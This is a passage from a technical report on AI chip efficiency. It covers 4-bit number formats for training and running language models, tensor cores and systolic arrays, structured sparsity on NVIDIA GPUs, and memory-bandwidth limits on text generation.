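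Evidence from outside NVIDIA is similar. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) tested another 4-bit format on Huawei's Ascend chips, with models from 1 billion to 30 billion weights. At least 75% of the training computation used 4-bit values, and the final loss was within about 1% of the full-precision loss. The experiments simulated the 4-bit arithmetic, so they measured its effect on accuracy but not on speed.

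#### What the exceptions cost

The layers kept in BF16 are a small part of the model but take a large part of the time. On Rubin, NVFP4 arithmetic is 8.75 times as fast as BF16 at peak. If 15% of the work stays in BF16 and the rest runs in NVFP4, the job takes 0.15 + 0.85 / 8.75, or about 0.25, of the time it would take entirely in BF16, a 4-fold speedup. Doing all of the work in FP8 would give a 4.4-fold speedup, so by these figures the recipe that Agrusa and colleagues tested would be no faster on Rubin than FP8 training. On Blackwell, where the gap between BF16 and NVFP4 is smaller, the same recipe gives a 2.8-fold speedup, compared with 2-fold for FP8.

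Keeping the sensitive layers in FP8 instead of BF16 would raise Rubin's speedup to about 7.6 times. NVIDIA's 2025 study recommends either format for these layers, but its 12-billion-weight model and all the models in the 2026 comparison used BF16.

Even a small gap in loss can take a lot of extra training to close. NVIDIA compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, which has coarser scales, on a model with 8 billion weights. After 1 trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% above BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to catch up with NVFP4. If closing a gap of one percentage point to BF16 took a similar amount of extra training, that training would use up about a quarter of the speedup. This is a rough guess from a single comparison, and developers who care more about test scores than loss may not need to close the gap.

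### Running models in 4 bits

Developers can quantize a trained model without retraining it. This is much easier than training in 4 bits, and the evidence for it is older. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) studied how best to use a fixed number of bits. A model with 30 billion weights at 8 bits each uses as much memory as one with 60 billion weights at 4 bits, and either could perform better. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion weights, quantizing only the weights and leaving the activations at 16 bits.

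For a given total number of bits, accuracy rose steadily as the weights went from 16 bits to 4, then fell at 3 bits, in nearly all of the model families and sizes. At 3 bits, the largest models of two families did little better than guessing. Cutting the block size from 1,024 weights to 64 at 4 bits improved accuracy almost as much as a fifth bit would have, while the extra scales added only 0.24 bits per weight.

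Four bits has since become the usual choice. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) calls 4-bit integers the widely used "lossless" level for language models and notes that going lower often degrades them. However, *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that quantizing a finished model below about 8 bits harms skills such as following instructions, damage that simple multiple-choice tests can miss.

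Models trained on more text are also harder to quantize. Kumar and colleagues trained small models on increasing amounts of text and then quantized them. The damage grew with the number of training tokens per weight, and it grew exponentially as the number of bits fell. Past a certain point, more training made the quantized model worse, even though the original kept improving. They explain that more training packs more information into each weight, so rounding the weight loses more. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) describes a similar turning point for models trained in low precision from the start, and finds that larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all delay it. Models of the same size as today's but with more training may therefore need more bits.

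Models that Kumar and colleagues trained with fewer bits lost less performance when quantized afterwards, because they had already adapted to rounding.

### Trading bits for parameters

A model with shorter numbers can make up for lost accuracy by having more of them. The question is then whether the larger model still costs less. Kumar and colleagues answered it with a formula for the effective number of parameters (the weights and a few other trained numbers). They fitted it to 465 training runs:

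effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits, and γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The formula is cubed because using fewer bits for each of three sets of numbers removes a share of the model's capacity. The three sets are the weights, the activations and the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens.

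If the computing needed is proportional to N × P, as it is when halving the bits doubles the speed, the best precision is the one that gives the most effective parameters per bit. That is the P that maximizes (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ / P, which is about 1.9γ. A γ of about 4 reproduces the main results of Kumar and colleagues and puts the best precision at about 7.6 bits, in line with their estimate of 7 to 8. At 4 bits, each parameter counts as only a quarter of a full-precision one, so the model needs four times as many parameters to compensate. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the race to lower precision in training might have to stop before it went below 4 bits.

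NVIDIA's later results are much better than this formula predicts. By the formula, a 12-billion-parameter model in 4 bits should be about as capable as a full-precision model with 3 billion parameters, and the same model in 8 bits about as capable as one with 8 billion. NVIDIA's 4-bit and 8-bit models had nearly the same scores. Kumar and colleagues worked with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and used plain rounding, without the measures NVIDIA needed for stable training. They noted that changes to a model's design can close much of the gap.

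Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, showed how much the method matters. They reshaped the weights and activations with Hadamard matrices before rounding them, and ignored gradients for numbers that the rounding had changed too much. They then measured what one parameter is worth at each precision, counting a 16-bit parameter as 1. The last two columns below follow from their measurements:

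| Bits | Worth of one parameter | Parameters needed for equal quality (4 bits = 1) | Cost: parameters × bits (4 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 35 | 8.8 |

A 4-bit model needs about 1.4 times as many parameters as a 16-bit one but costs only about a third as much to run. A 2-bit model needs 4.4 times as many parameters as a 4-bit one, and each parameter costs half as much, so the model costs more than twice as much to run. Training still worked at 1 bit, but the model would have to be 35 times as large.

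These figures come from models with at most 800 million parameters. The backward pass ran in 16 bits, so the figures apply to running a model, not training it.

### Shortening only the weights

If only the weights are shortened, instead of all three sets of numbers, the factor in the formula is no longer cubed, and the effective parameters per bit become (1 − e^(−P/γ)) / P. This ratio has no peak and keeps rising as the bits fall, so under the formula, a larger model with shorter weights always has more effective parameters for the same amount of memory.

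Maskey and colleagues tested this prediction by training three models of about 7.8 gigabytes each on 150 billion tokens per model. They used quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model can adapt to the rounding. The forward pass uses the rounded weights, while the backward pass updates a more precise copy.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU, %) | School math (GSM8K, %) | Code (HumanEval, %) | Tokens per second, one user |
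|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, 16 bits | 33.2 | 27.9 | 12.8 | 89 |
| 12 billion weights, 4 bits | 50.9 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 79 |
| 31 billion weights, 1 bit | 51.6 | 45.3 | 18.3 | 61 |

The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine of twelve tests, mostly by small margins, and both beat the 16-bit model on all twelve. So 1-bit weights are a reasonable choice for a developer whose only limit is memory. But the 1-bit model was about a quarter slower than the 4-bit one, even for a single user, because the GPU had no circuits for 1-bit weights and had to convert them to BF16 before multiplying.

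The speed advantage of short weights depends on how many requests the chip handles at once. With one request, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights, and shorter weights arrive faster. With many requests, it uses each weight many times per fetch, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. In tests on a single matrix, Maskey and colleagues found no speedup from short weights at 256 requests. A model with 31 billion weights also needs about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per token as one with 12 billion, in both training and use.

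Training with very short weights goes back to BitNet, a transformer whose weights have about one bit each from the start of training. Its successor, BitNet b1.58, popularized ternary weights, according to *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026). A ternary weight can only be −1, 0 or +1, so it can carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. Advocates of these designs reported that accuracy fell little or not at all, while Kumar and colleagues found large drops. Maskey and colleagues say the results differ partly because advocates judged their models mainly by loss and similar measures, not by the text the models wrote, and because critics often left out block scales and other good rounding techniques.

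The newest results show a clear loss of accuracy even with good techniques. In *Few Bits, One Law*, a paper from Meta, Yi, Elgamal and colleagues (2026) took finished Llama 3 models and trained them further with rounding switched on. For a model with 1 billion weights and 16-bit activations, average accuracy on eight tests was 58.5% at full precision, 55.5% with 2-bit weights and 51.8% with 1-bit weights. Converting the same model to 2-bit weights without further training reduced its accuracy to about 38%.

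Yi and colleagues then shortened everything at once, to 2-bit weights, 4-bit activations and a 2-bit cache:

| Model | Accuracy at full precision (%) | Accuracy in the short formats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion weights | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| 8 billion weights | 70.1 | 59.8 |

Earlier methods did far worse, and the best-known competitor got 37.9% on the largest model. But the shortened 8-billion-weight model is only slightly better than the 1-billion-weight model at full precision. Their weights take up about the same memory, since 8 billion × 2 bits equals 1 billion × 16 bits. The smaller model needs far fewer multiplications, so the larger one's extra arithmetic brings little benefit. Yi and colleagues reused the training settings of the 3-billion-weight model for the largest one and expect that a proper search would narrow its gap. Even so, the shortened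 8-billion-weight model did no better than the shortened 3-billion-weight one.

The average can also hide larger losses on some tasks. Yi and colleagues tested another 1-billion-weight model with 2-bit weights on tasks where it had to write its answers. Compared with full precision, it scored about the same on one coding test (62% against 60%), but fell from 54% to 48% on school math and from 46% to 32% on a second coding test.

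### Is 4 bits a floor?

The hard limit is one bit per parameter, but shorter formats stop helping well before that, because the extra parameters the model needs cancel the savings. Halving the bits at most doubles the speed, so going from 4 bits to 2 helps only if the model needs less than twice as many parameters. By Panferov and colleagues' figures, a 2-bit parameter would have to be worth at least 0.35 of a 16-bit one to break even, but they measured 0.16. A 3-bit parameter came much closer, at 0.43 against a break-even value of 0.53.

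The most economical precision has fallen as rounding methods have improved. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits in November 2024, and Panferov and colleagues put it at about 4 bits three months later, both with small models. Another improvement of that size would make 3-bit arithmetic worthwhile, and perhaps 2-bit arithmetic too. The results of Yi and colleagues are a sign that methods are still improving below 4 bits, but not yet enough to make the shorter format worthwhile.

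Training below 4 bits is further off than running below 4 bits. Several methods from 2026 train models with 1- to 3-bit weights, but they use these short formats for the forward pass. *WinQ* (2026), for example, covers 1- to 4-bit weights with 8- to 16-bit activations and speeds up earlier methods of quantization-aware training by up to four times, but it is meant to produce a model that is efficient to run. Maskey and colleagues point out that quantization-aware training usually takes more computation and memory than ordinary training, because the backward pass still runs in high precision. No study from 2026 seems to report training a language model with gradients of fewer than 4 bits. Since 4-bit training already needs stochastic rounding, Hadamard matrices and some layers in higher precision, a 2-bit matrix unit would have no proven use in training today.

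Developers who train in FP8 can still gain some speed before they reach the lowest workable precision. Moving to NVFP4 doubles peak speed on Rubin, and would give a speedup of about 1.7 times if 15% of the work stayed in FP8.

Lower precision has more left to gain in memory than in arithmetic, but the returns are shrinking in both. According to the curve that Maskey and colleagues fitted to their experiments, going from 16 bits per weight to 4.25 (4 bits plus a share of the block's scale) makes each gigabyte of weights worth about 2.7 times as much. Going from 4.25 bits to 1.25 raises that by only a further 1.5 times or so.

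## Matrix units: tensor cores and structured sparsity

Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply, but on an ordinary processor multiplication uses only a small share of the energy. Most of it goes to reading and decoding the instruction and moving the numbers to the arithmetic circuit. Matrix units have removed almost all of this overhead by doing many multiplications per instruction. NVIDIA's matrix units can also skip some multiplications by zero. This feature doubles the rated speed of most NVIDIA chips, but few developers have used it.

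### The cost of one multiply-add

A multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. To perform one, a processor fetches the instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the right circuits. It then reads the two factors and the running total from registers, the small stores closest to the arithmetic circuits, does the calculation, and writes the new total back.

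In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, fetching, decoding and reading take 30 picojoules, while the FP16 multiplication and addition take 1.5. General-purpose processors have far more overhead, partly because they also reorder instructions to run them sooner. Dally's example is an ARM core that uses 250 picojoules per instruction, while adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032.

### Many multiply-adds per instruction

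A chip can spread the overhead by doing more arithmetic per instruction. NVIDIA's Pascal GPU of 2016 had an instruction for a four-way dot product, which multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products. A year later, Volta had the first tensor cores, which multiply two small matrices in one instruction.

Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, each with four rows and four columns. The result has 16 entries, and each entry is the sum of four products, so the calculation takes 64 multiply-adds. With ordinary instructions, the chip fetches and decodes 64 instructions and reads 192 numbers from its registers, three for each multiply-add. With a matrix instruction, it fetches and decodes one instruction and reads 48 numbers: 16 for each input matrix and 16 running totals.

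Larger matrices spread the overhead further, because the arithmetic grows faster than the data. For two n × n matrices, the chip reads 3/n numbers per multiply-add and needs 1/n³ instructions. Dally's table of energy per instruction has the same pattern:

| Instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Total energy ÷ arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 21 |
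| Four-way FP16 dot product | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| FP16 matrix instruction | 110 | 30 | 1.27 |
| INT8 matrix instruction | 160 | 30 | 1.19 |

Dally lists the overhead as 2000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two are percentages of the arithmetic energy, but the last two match the picojoule figures only as percentages of the total, so the last column here is calculated from those figures. The 30-picojoule figure is a simplification, since an instruction with larger matrices has more numbers to read.

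The last column falls about 18-fold, and removing the remaining 30 picojoules from the INT8 instruction would save only another 16%, so this gain is clearly one-time. Dally credits complex instructions with about 12.5-fold of the 1,000-fold rise in speed over the decade to 2023.

Overhead could again take a larger share of an instruction's energy. Shorter numbers need less energy per multiply-add, so a 4-bit instruction would have to do more multiply-adds to keep the 30-picojoule overhead at the same share. Rubin's longer dot products increase the number of multiply-adds per instruction. According to NVIDIA, a matrix multiplication that takes four passes on Blackwell takes two on Rubin.

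### Tensor cores beside ordinary units

An NVIDIA GPU consists of many copies of the same core, each with its own memory, ordinary arithmetic units and tensor cores. Rubin has 224 of these cores, each with four tensor cores. According to *FHECore* (2026), tensor cores only multiply matrices, and separate units move data to and from them. The ordinary units do everything else, such as adding up a row of numbers or calculating memory addresses.

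Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, list the FP16 speed of both kinds of unit on four GPUs:

| GPU | Ordinary units (trillion operations per second) | Tensor cores (trillion operations per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | 31 | 125 | 4 |
| A100 (Ampere) | 78 | 312 | 4 |
| H200 (Hopper) | 134 | 989 | 7 |
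| B200 (Blackwell) | 80 | 2,250 | 28 |

The ratio depends on how much of the chip the designers give to each kind of unit, so it doesn't have to match the 18-fold saving in energy. It has grown because NVIDIA has used most of its additional transistors for tensor cores, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026). On the B200, the ordinary units even became slower. This shift has a limit too, because models still need some ordinary arithmetic.

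Now that the overhead is mostly gone, making tensor cores faster takes more multipliers, shorter numbers or a higher clock speed. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) breaks down the 3.5-fold increase in dense FP4 speed from Blackwell to Rubin into 1.4 times as many cores, a clock 1.25 times as fast and tensor cores twice as wide. NVIDIA moved to a denser manufacturing process to fit the extra circuits that the wider tensor cores need.

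### Systolic arrays

Google's TPUs spread the overhead over much larger matrices. Their matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each hold one weight. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described the design in the late 1970s. It is called systolic because data flows through it like blood pumped by the heart.

Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right in every clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a total arriving from above and passes the new total down. Take a grid of four cells with weights 2 and 4 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row. The input 5 enters the top row, and one cycle later the input 6 enters the bottom row:

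| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 4) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 5 = 10 | | | |
| 2 | next input | 4 × 5 = 20 | 10 + 3 × 6 = 28 | |
| 3 | next input | next input | next input | 20 + 1 × 6 = 26 |

The two dot products, 28 and 26, come out at the bottom. The chip read each input once and used it twice. A 128-by-128 grid would use each input 128 times and do 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle without reading any intermediate totals from memory.

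Large grids waste capacity on matrices that don't fit them. A weight matrix 130 columns wide needs two passes through a grid of 128 columns, and the second pass uses only two columns, so about half of the cells' capacity goes unused. Many small tensor cores waste less on such matrices, but they use each number they fetch fewer times.

### Where the energy goes inside the chip

Once instructions use little energy, most of the energy goes to moving numbers around the chip. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) gives 5 picojoules for reading a 32-bit number from a memory of a few kilobytes next to the arithmetic, and 50 picojoules for reading it from a memory of several megabytes elsewhere on the chip. A 16-bit number should take about half as much. Reading both factors of an FP16 multiplication from the large memory would therefore use about 50 picojoules, compared with 1.5 picojoules for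 the arithmetic.

Reusing data reduces the energy spent on fetching it, just as reuse reduces instruction overhead. If the chip uses each number four times, fetching takes 12.5 picojoules per multiply-add, still eight times the energy of the arithmetic. At 128 uses, it takes 0.4 picojoules. Chips therefore copy blocks of data from the large memory into small buffers and use them there as often as possible. Dally notes that most of the energy of a memory access goes to sending bits along wires, so shorter distances save energy even if the memory cells stay the same.

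Dally's 2023 talk divides an accelerator's energy use into six parts: three buffers (for inputs, weights and running totals), a smaller store for the totals, the arithmetic, and data movement. The largest part, apparently data movement, takes 47%, and the other five take 6% to 16% each. Even if the 47% were the arithmetic, storage and data movement would use more than half of the energy.

Planning data movement better can save some of this energy. Using a design tool called MAGNet, NVIDIA's researchers reused data at several levels of memory and improved energy efficiency on an image-recognition network by 43%. This gain also has a limit, because each number has to travel to the multiplier at least once.

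### Skipping half of the multiplications

Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can save work by skipping these multiplications. Many of a model's weights are close to zero, and developers can set them to exactly zero, which is called pruning. But zeros in random places are hard to exploit because the chip has to find the remaining numbers and match them with the right inputs. Dally says this irregularity easily cancels the savings, and that two research chips built to exploit such zeros gained little as complete systems.

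Structured sparsity avoids the problem with a fixed pattern. Since Ampere in 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have supported the 2:4 pattern, in which at most two of every four neighboring numbers are nonzero. The chip stores those two numbers and a 2-bit position for each. It uses the positions to pick the two matching inputs out of four, so it can compute a dot product twice as long in the same time.

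For example, suppose a group has weights 0.9, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.4, and its inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 3. The full dot product is 1.05. Pruning keeps only 0.9 and −0.4, so the result is 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.6. Because pruning can cause errors of this size, developers usually train a pruned model further so that its remaining weights can adjust.

The 2:4 sparsity pattern cuts weight storage by less than half because the positions of the remaining weights must also be stored. Two 8-bit weights and their positions take 20 bits for each group of four, an average of 5 bits per weight instead of 8.

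#### Pruning compared with shorter numbers

A developer who wants more speed can prune the weights or store them in a shorter format. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compared the two on three generations of GPUs. As long as the hardware offered a shorter format, using it was both faster and more accurate than pruning. For normally distributed random numbers, pruning causes an error of about 36%, however precisely the remaining numbers are stored. A 5-bit integer format uses the same memory as 2:4 sparsity with 8-bit numbers and has an error of 5.5%. Even at 3 bits, the shorter format has a lower error than pruning, 27% against 37%.

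Pruning therefore helps only after a chip has reached its shortest format. In that format, Qin measured speedups of 1.3 to 1.7 times for individual layers, rather than the nominal 2. In a complete system with an H100, a pruned FP8 model processed prompts 27% faster and generated answers 16 to 18% faster than the unpruned one.

Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Qin tested versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on school math:

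| Format and pattern | Unpruned (%) | Pruned, no retraining (%) | Retrained on 1 billion tokens (%) | Retrained on 13 billion tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 2:4 | 55.2 | 2.8 | 30.8 | 63.2 |
| NVFP4, Blackwell's pattern | 46.0 | 2.0 | 13.2 | not available |

Blackwell uses a different pattern for 4-bit numbers. It divides every eight numbers into four neighboring pairs and keeps two pairs, so it often has to drop a large number along with its small neighbor. A model retrained for the 2:4 pattern stopped working when Qin converted it to pairs.

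Pruning fewer weights damages models less, but the hardware doesn't support it directly. Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *SlideSparse* that pruning half of the weights cut a Qwen3 model's reasoning accuracy from 54% to 15%. They instead pruned two of every eight weights and split the remaining six into three overlapping groups that fit the 2:4 pattern. The chip then does six multiplications instead of eight, which limits the speedup to 1.33 times, and they measured about that much.

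#### Why training gains little

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications of about the same size: one in the forward pass, one in the backward pass that uses the transposed weights, and one that computes the weight gradients.

*Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the 2:4 pattern has to run along the direction in which the chip adds up products, and that swapping rows and columns changes that direction. If only the first two columns of a 4×4 block of weights are nonzero, every row fits the pattern, but the first two columns contain no zeros. The backward pass, which uses the transposed weights, therefore cannot use the sparse mode. If the forward multiplication took a third of training time, doubling its speed alone would make training 1.2 times as fast.

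*ELAS* (2026) describes an attempt to get around this by pruning activations instead of weights, using an activation function that already produces many zeros.

#### How much developers have used it

Weight sparsity required developers to prune and retrain a model for a modest speedup, so few adopted it. Ibarra and colleagues say that nobody used it. According to Qin, vLLM and LLM Compressor, two of the most widely used open-source tools for running compressed models, removed support for it in 2026.

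Chu and colleagues report that AMD dropped sparsity for low-precision formats from its MI355X to save chip area, and that Blackwell Ultra is 50% faster than Blackwell at dense FP4 but no faster at sparse FP4. Sparsity doubled the speed on Blackwell, so it adds only a third on Blackwell Ultra. Rubin's sparse rating is 1.4 times its dense one.

### Rubin's adaptive compression

NVIDIA moved sparsity from the weights to the activations on Rubin, and the chip selects which values to drop while the model runs. Chu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the hardware would skip only values that were already zero, so accuracy would not suffer. But the method NVIDIA later described keeps two of every four values, and the two it drops may be nonzero.

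Rubin uses structured sparsity mainly in attention, where the model gives each pair of tokens a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the model uses these shares to combine information from the tokens. Rubin computes all the scores but keeps only two of every four, so softmax and the next matrix multiplication work on half as many numbers.

Dropping scores can be nearly harmless because softmax exaggerates differences. Scores of 5, 4, 0 and −1 get shares of 72.6%, 26.7%, 0.5% and 0.2%. Without the last two, the first two get 73.1% and 26.9%. But if all four scores were equal, each would get 25%, and dropping two would discard half of the information.

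NVIDIA told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that both steps run about twice as fast, that most models need no retraining, and that accuracy on its tests stayed close to that of the dense version. ServeTheHome, which reported the talk, noted that NVIDIA's image comparison was a single handpicked example. The effect on a whole model depends on the share of running time these steps take. If they took 30%, doubling their speed would save 15% of the total.

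Qin's tests on older GPUs give some independent support. Qin kept the two largest of every four attention scores in two models with 8 billion weights and compared the results with those from shorter formats. Accuracy changed by between −3.6 and +1.2 percentage points on school math and improved by 0.6 to 6.6 points on finding information in long texts. The older GPUs had to select and pack the scores in software, which made this step about half as fast as the dense version. Rubin can compress the scores as they leave the tensor core's memory, which should remove much of that slowdown.

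*VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the cloud company Nebius and MIT, uses the same hardware to improve accuracy instead of speed. It stores each set of activations as the sum of two sparse FP4 matrices, so four numbers still take four FP4 values. The second matrix can correct the first. For example, 4.7 might become 4 in the first matrix and 0.75 in the second, for a total of 4.75, while the chip leaves out a neighbor close to zero.

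On a Nemotron model with about 30 billion weights, this raised accuracy on a competition-math test from 78.9% with plain FP4 rounding to 86.7%, compared with 87.8% in BF16. With a better rounding method, accuracy rose only from 81.1% to 82.2%, and on a smaller model that method did slightly better without the second matrix. With the second matrix, the number of multiplications is the same as in dense FP4, so sparsity brings no speedup.

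### What specialization costs

A chip that gets most of its speed from tensor cores is fast only for programs that are mostly matrix multiplication. If 5% of a model's operations have to run on ordinary units, and the two kinds of unit do not run at the same time, those operations would take about 17% of the time on a V100 and 60% on a B200, based on the speeds that Dongarra and colleagues list. A new kind of model that relied less on matrix multiplication could therefore lose most of the benefit of recent chips, even if it needed fewer operations in total.

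Softmax already causes this problem in today's models because it relies on exponentials, which tensor cores cannot compute. NVIDIA says softmax can become a bottleneck as tensor cores get faster, and Rubin's GPU cores compute 16-bit exponentials four times as fast as Blackwell's to keep up.

A newer chip can also be slower in some number formats. Rubin does 17.5 quadrillion FP8 operations per second but only 250 trillion on 8-bit integers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. The H100 does 2 quadrillion on 8-bit integers, so a model prepared in that format for the H100 could run at an eighth of the speed on Rubin. Developers would have to convert it to FP8 to benefit from Rubin.

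Scientific programs often need 64-bit numbers, and peak 64-bit speed fell from 67 trillion operations per second on the H200 to 40 trillion on the B200 and 33 trillion on Rubin. Dongarra and colleagues recovered some of this loss on a B200 by building 64-bit results out of many 8-bit integer multiplications, which doubled the speed on a standard supercomputer test. That method can gain much less on Rubin, because its integer arithmetic is slow.

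Software also has to change with the hardware. Ibarra and colleagues report that engineers had to rewrite their matrix routines from scratch when they moved from Hopper to Blackwell. Rubin can run the Blackwell versions, but its successor, Feynman, will again require many new ones.

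## Memory bandwidth and links between chips

Lower-precision numbers and matrix units have made arithmetic so fast that many jobs now spend more time fetching numbers than multiplying them. Memory bandwidth on NVIDIA's largest GPUs has risen about 26-fold since 2016. Most of that increase came from steps that chipmakers have taken several times and can probably take again, but at rising cost.

### The bandwidth limit

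A chip cannot work faster than its peak throughput, and it cannot work faster than its memory can feed it. The memory's limit is the bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the job does on each byte it reads. The lower of the two limits sets the speed:

achieved speed ≤ the lower of (peak throughput) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Engineers call this the roofline model because a graph of the limit rises with operations per byte and then flattens, like a roof.

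If each token in a language model passes through 100 billion weights stored in NVFP4, at 4.5 bits each, the weights take up 56 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of them to produce one token, and Rubin's memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second allows about 340 such passes a second. Each pass takes about 200 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for every weight, or 3.6 operations per byte. The chip therefore does 68 trillion operations per second, 0.2% of its peak of 35 quadrillion. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would produce tokens no faster.

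A job has to do about 1,800 operations per byte it reads from memory to keep Rubin's NVFP4 multipliers fully busy, but only about 210 in BF16, where the chip's peak rate is lower.

### Why generating text runs into the limit

Running a language model has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the prompt together, so it uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and it must read the weights again for each one. Ma and Patterson explain that arithmetic therefore often limits prefill, while memory limits decoding.

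Batching, or answering many requests at once, lets the chip use each read of the weights for every request in the batch. In the example above, a batch of about 510 requests would raise the operations per byte enough to make arithmetic the limit, and the chip could then produce 175,000 tokens per second instead of 340.

Real systems gain less, because each request also has its own cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens. Unlike the weights, this cache is not shared between requests, and the chip has to read it for every new token. Mixture-of-experts models are also difficult because each token uses only some of the weights, but the tokens in a large batch use different ones, so the chip reads nearly all of them.

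Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through a realistic case in which Kimi K2.6, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, runs on a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs with a combined memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. The model has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

Reading the weights 1,000 times takes the rack 868 milliseconds, however many requests it is answering. Reading the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per request. The arithmetic, including prefill for the next prompts, takes 1.5 milliseconds per request. Memory and arithmetic work at the same time, so the slower one sets the pace:

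| Requests at once | Memory time (seconds) | Arithmetic time (seconds) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.002 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 868 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 667,000 | 768 |
| 2,000 | 1.87 | 3.00 | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to about 870 requests, larger batches produce more tokens with little added delay for each user. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and extra requests only make everyone wait longer.

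These are ideal figures. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs on NVIDIA GPUs and found that real systems reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only about 30% of peak memory bandwidth. The 30% figure also reflects time the GPUs spend exchanging data, so the share for memory alone is probably higher. At 30%, the Rubin GPU in the first example would manage about 100 passes a second instead of 340.

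Longer prompts can shift the limit toward either arithmetic or memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's model, a system given prompts of 25,000 tokens reaches its arithmetic limit at only 130 requests, because prefill takes more arithmetic as prompts grow. This assumes the system processes every prompt from scratch. An AI agent that works through a task in many steps can keep its cache from one step to the next, and then most of the work is reading the cache.

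Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, looked at decoding on its own and found that agents make it extremely memory-bound. A coding agent's context, the text it has to take into account, can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens and sometimes exceeds a million. They also point out that the caches have to fit into memory, a limit the roofline model leaves out. Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so a context of 300,000 tokens needs about 10.5 gigabytes. If the model with 100 billion weights had caches of that size, a Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory could hold the weights and 22 such requests. Each pass would read almost the whole memory, which the GPU can do 67 times a second. It would therefore produce about 1,500 tokens per second.

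Developers have found ways to use spare arithmetic capacity to reduce the need for memory bandwidth. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache with multi-head latent attention, which by Epoch AI's estimate roughly quadruples the arithmetic of attention but greatly reduces the data read from memory. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about threefold for decoding and 1.6- to 2-fold overall. These methods help only while arithmetic units are idle, so they cannot make up for slow memory indefinitely.

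### How high-bandwidth memory works

A computer's main memory is made of DRAM chips, which store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. High-bandwidth memory stacks up to 16 thin DRAM chips and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the stacks sit next to the processor on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Ordinary circuit boards cannot fit wires so close together.

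A stack's bandwidth is its number of data pins (connections) times the speed of each pin. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 pins, and Ma and Patterson list a speed of 8 gigabits per second per pin for this generation, for a total of 2,048 gigabytes per second.

NVIDIA's plans for Rubin CPX, a prefill chip announced in 2025, show how the interposer raises bandwidth by allowing more pins. The chip was to use GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards, which sits outside the processor's package. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected 512 pins at 32 gigabits per second each, or 2 terabytes per second in total. The ordinary Rubin GPU would have 16,384 pins, each a third as fast, giving it ten times the bandwidth. GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as the ordinary Rubin's memory, which makes it attractive for work that needs little bandwidth.

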